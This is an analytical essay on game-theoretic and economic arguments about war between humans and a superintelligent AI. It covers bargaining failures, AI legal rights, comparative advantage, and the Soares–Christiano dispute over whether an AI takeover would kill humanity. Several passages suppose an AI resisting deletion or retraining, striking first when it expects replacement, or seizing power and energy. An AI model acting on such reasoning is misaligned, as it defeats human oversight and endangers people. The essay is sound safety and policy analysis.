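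Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree badly about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of military victory. There has never been a war between humans and AIs, and some weapons that harm people, such as germs and poison gas, would do nothing to software. People used to thinking of AI as a docile tool might put their chance of winning at 100 per cent. The AI could try to correct them, but both sides have a reason to bluff, so people might not believe it. If it proved its strength by showing how it would get into their military networks, they could block the way in.

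Deals also fail when one side is getting stronger. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 a year for ten years. If they fight a war, each side loses 5 and the winner takes everything from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 50 per cent this year but will be 90 per cent from next year on. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 = 495. If they wait, a war next year will be worth 0.9 × 900 − 5 = 805 to the AI, so it will leave them at most 95 of the remaining 900. Even if the AI gave them the whole 100 this year, they would get at most 195 in total. Humans therefore do better to attack at once, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first.

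Both sides would prefer an equal split for all ten years, which is worth 500 to each. The AI can promise this, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is stronger. Israel faced a similar problem in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor rather than wait to see what Iraq would do with a bomb. Goldstein thinks AI is an extreme case because its abilities can increase suddenly, especially if AI systems start improving themselves.

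An AI that expects to grow stronger would rather wait. But an AI that expects its makers to replace it with a newer model may never have a better chance of winning than it has today, so it could have a reason to try even if the odds were poor.

The subject of the deal can cause the same problem. Installing an off switch would weaken the AI, while letting it improve itself would make it stronger, so either agreement would change what each side could demand in the next negotiation. Allowing only a little self-improvement doesn't solve the problem, because it still shifts power slightly.

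Even a war between humans and an AI could stop short of extermination. Human enemies often observe limits, such as sparing cities or not using gas, because each has cities and soldiers that the other could attack in return. Goldstein worries that an AI may have no civilians, towns or territory to threaten, so there would be no obvious limit for both sides to observe. In the game he uses to illustrate this, a limited war is better for both sides than a total one, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. He suggests creating some symmetry on purpose, for example by giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the city were attacked.

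### Legal rights for AIs

If humans and AIs can't trust each other's promises, one remedy is to make some of those promises enforceable. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as the law does for companies. They propose this because they think it would make people safer, not because of AI consciousness or welfare.

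An AI is currently its owner's property. A company that finds its AI has slightly wrong goals will want to retrain or delete it, so the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with made-up payoffs, in which "attack" covers anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including switching off the AI.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
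| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. A contract not to attack would not help, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it and perhaps no one to sue.

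Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some time on a company's computers, then make another trade like it. If each trade is worth 3 to both sides, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack, so peace is worth more than war. An AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose by breaking the law, but people can fine one that owns property.

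Salib and Goldstein think a simple right not to be deleted would help much less than trade. Every time people respected it, they would give up something they wanted and get little back, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it sooner or later. Trade benefits both sides, which gives both a reason to continue.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Also, all these people were dealing with others of roughly equal ability, whom they could not have replaced with machines.

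The arithmetic is also sensitive to discounting, which counts later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace came out ahead. But with discounting, even an endless series of trades has a limited value. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the whole series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 needed for peace to win. With these payoffs, peace wins only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. A small chance at each trade that the arrangement will collapse has the same effect as discounting.

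In the model, trade also keeps creating wealth forever, while conquest brings only a one-time gain. But a superintelligence that had seized the world's factories could run them and keep creating wealth too. The model should compare how much the AI could produce with and without us.

The most obvious objection is that rights would let an AI get rich and use the money to buy weapons or make itself more capable until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how it uses its computers. They also argue that an AI strong enough to threaten us would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst the rights delay the war. But the delay could be harmful if people might have won the early war and would certainly lose the later one. The duties would also work only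 if regulators could tell when a very clever AI was breaking them.

Salib and Goldstein propose rights as a restraint on AIs that could hurt us badly but would run a real risk in doing so, not on every AI. If the first AI to be considered for rights is far more powerful than that, they write, "We are dead either way."

### What comparative advantage protects

An AI that was better than people at everything might still trade with them. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Betty is worse than Alice at tax returns but has a comparative advantage in them, because she gives up less by doing them.

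In the same way, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might not want to use its scarce chips to control the robots that maintained its computers. It could have people do the maintenance in exchange for something they wanted, perhaps the formula for a new vaccine. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes each chip could find, and the more it would gain by leaving the maintenance to us.

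But this shows only that trading with someone is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose a town uses 100 units of energy a day and does work for the AI that saves it 10. The AI gains by trading with the town instead of leaving it alone. If it killed the townspeople and took their energy, it would lose the 10 and gain 100. Comparative advantage explains why Alice hires Betty, but the police or Alice's conscience stops her from taking Betty's house.

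It doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage either. If a robot could do a person's daily work with 1 unit of energy, the AI would pay no more than about 1 unit for that work, so someone who needs 3 units a day to stay alive couldn't live on it.

Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They say that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI that is short of chips, since people don't need chips to survive, and they think a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But making chips takes energy, metal and land, so a shortage of chips could turn into a shortage of things that people do need.

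Trade also ends when the stronger side finds a better alternative. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that we keep cows partly because we can't yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces. If we learn to grow meat cheaply in factories, there may be far fewer cows. He says a superintelligence would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needed no payment.

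### A costly fight for a small prize

Killing humanity might not be worth the effort, even for an AI that could do it. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, the economist Gans asks why a patient superintelligence would fight over "a relatively small prize" when nearly all the universe's resources are elsewhere. He adds that if humans don't threaten it, attacking them would only make them more of a threat.

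Gans also thinks a new superintelligence would want to keep its options open, because it wouldn't know everything on Earth that might one day be useful to it, and it might never get back some of what it destroyed. Suppose killing everyone would gain it 0.01, but there is a 1 per cent chance that living humans will later be worth 10 to it. Keeping them alive then has an expected value of 0.1, which is more than 0.01, so it should keep them alive.

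This is a stronger reason not to destroy the Earth carelessly than to leave billions of people alone, because an AI could keep the option open with a few thousand people in a reserve, or with detailed records of our genes and brains. Gans concedes that the AI might control us by some other means, and that we probably wouldn't notice.

He also expects progress to be slow, because a machine improving itself, like us, couldn't be sure that a more intelligent successor would share its goals or wouldn't compete with it. It might stop improving itself, or at least wait until it had solved this problem, which could give people time. But an AI with rivals might not be able to wait, just as companies that worry about AI keep building it because their competitors do.

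### Soares and Christiano on a billionth of the universe

In a reply to Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI that killed humanity would end up with between a billionth and a trillionth more resources than one that spared us. An AI that spared us would lose resources mainly through delay, because it would have to build more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. He guessed the delay would be about a month. Even a short delay would leave the AI with slightly fewer resources, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach.

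If the gain is that small, almost any preference about humans would outweigh it. An AI that cared about our survival a millionth as much as about everything else would spare us, since it would give up at most a billionth of everything else by doing so. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. He couldn't think of a plausible account of an AI's psychology that would make anyone confident it didn't care about us at all.

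An AI that slightly disliked humans would be as willing to give up a billionth of the universe to get rid of them as one that slightly liked them would be to spare them. Christiano argued that Soares's essay had focused on resources when the outcome depended on how the AI felt about people.

He still thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. He considered three causes more likely than an indifferent AI gathering resources. AI systems might be at war with each other, in which case a few days' lead could win one a much larger share of resources, even though hurrying would gain AIs as a whole almost nothing. A fairly weak AI might kill people during the takeover, to carry out a threat or because it had no safer way to stop them from resisting. Or the AI might want something other than as many resources as possible. It might be impatient, want to turn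 this particular planet into a data centre, or not like us very much.

So the one-billionth figure is reassuring mainly about an AI that has already won and has no serious rivals. While several AIs are still competing, or humans could still defeat one of them, an AI may have to give up far more to spare people.

Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about the question. He expected one AI to gain a decisive lead so quickly that long fights over resources were unlikely. He also thought that making an AI care even slightly about us, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

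Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans. But he compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and then change it to suit themselves, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might replace us with an improved version, which he would count as killing us.

Christiano has replied elsewhere that someone who tries to help other creatures, and learns that they would hate the result, usually tries something else. This is true of most kind people, but applying it to an AI assumes that the AI's concern for us includes respect for what we want. Soares doubts that this is the most likely form for a very small amount of concern to take.

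Soares claimed that watching humans would be harder than killing them. Another participant replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every living person using a tiny fraction of its total resources. That seems right for an AI with the resources of a solar system, though not for one that has just taken over a few data centres.

Christiano has the stronger argument about incentives. Soares's essay is about an AI that gives no weight to people, and it is hard to be sure that the weight would be exactly zero. The language models of 2026 seem to have more than a billionth of concern for us, though nobody has shown that this concern would persist in a superintelligent AI. One participant who broadly agreed with Christiano first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered the estimate to about 20 per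 cent.

### Surviving and being in charge

All these estimates assume that AI has already taken control, so they are about whether humans survive, not who decides what happens next. An AI that gave up a billionth of the universe to spare us would still control the rest.

Soares mostly wants the future of the physical universe to be wonderful, and thinks it matters comparatively little whether humanity gets a small corner of it. One of his critics objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The critic argued that if death is far from certain, it is misleading to tell the public that everyone will almost certainly die, just as it would be misleading for a climate campaigner to say that missing the next emissions target will kill everybody. Soares replied that he did expect people to die, in the ordinary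 sense. He thought it plausible that an AI would store copies of our brains and sell them to aliens, but he didn't think this should stop anyone from calling the danger lethal.

The critic is right that the claim that AI would take control and the claim that it would kill us need separate evidence. A strong case for the first does not establish the second, and reasons to think AI would spare us would not reassure someone who wants humans to govern themselves.

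People can live comfortably without being in control. Under British rule, many Indian princes kept their palaces and incomes while Britain decided their foreign policy and could depose them. Humans under a superintelligence might live much better than they do now, but the arrangement would last only as long as it suited the AI, because humans could not enforce it.

Humans might also have to give up some control to survive. If they are dangerous to a superintelligence mainly because they could build another one, it would probably insist on deciding what they did with computers, and perhaps on monitoring their compliance. Humans could also lose control without a war. If AIs with legal rights earned more than people year after year, the AIs could come to own nearly everything through legally enforceable contracts.
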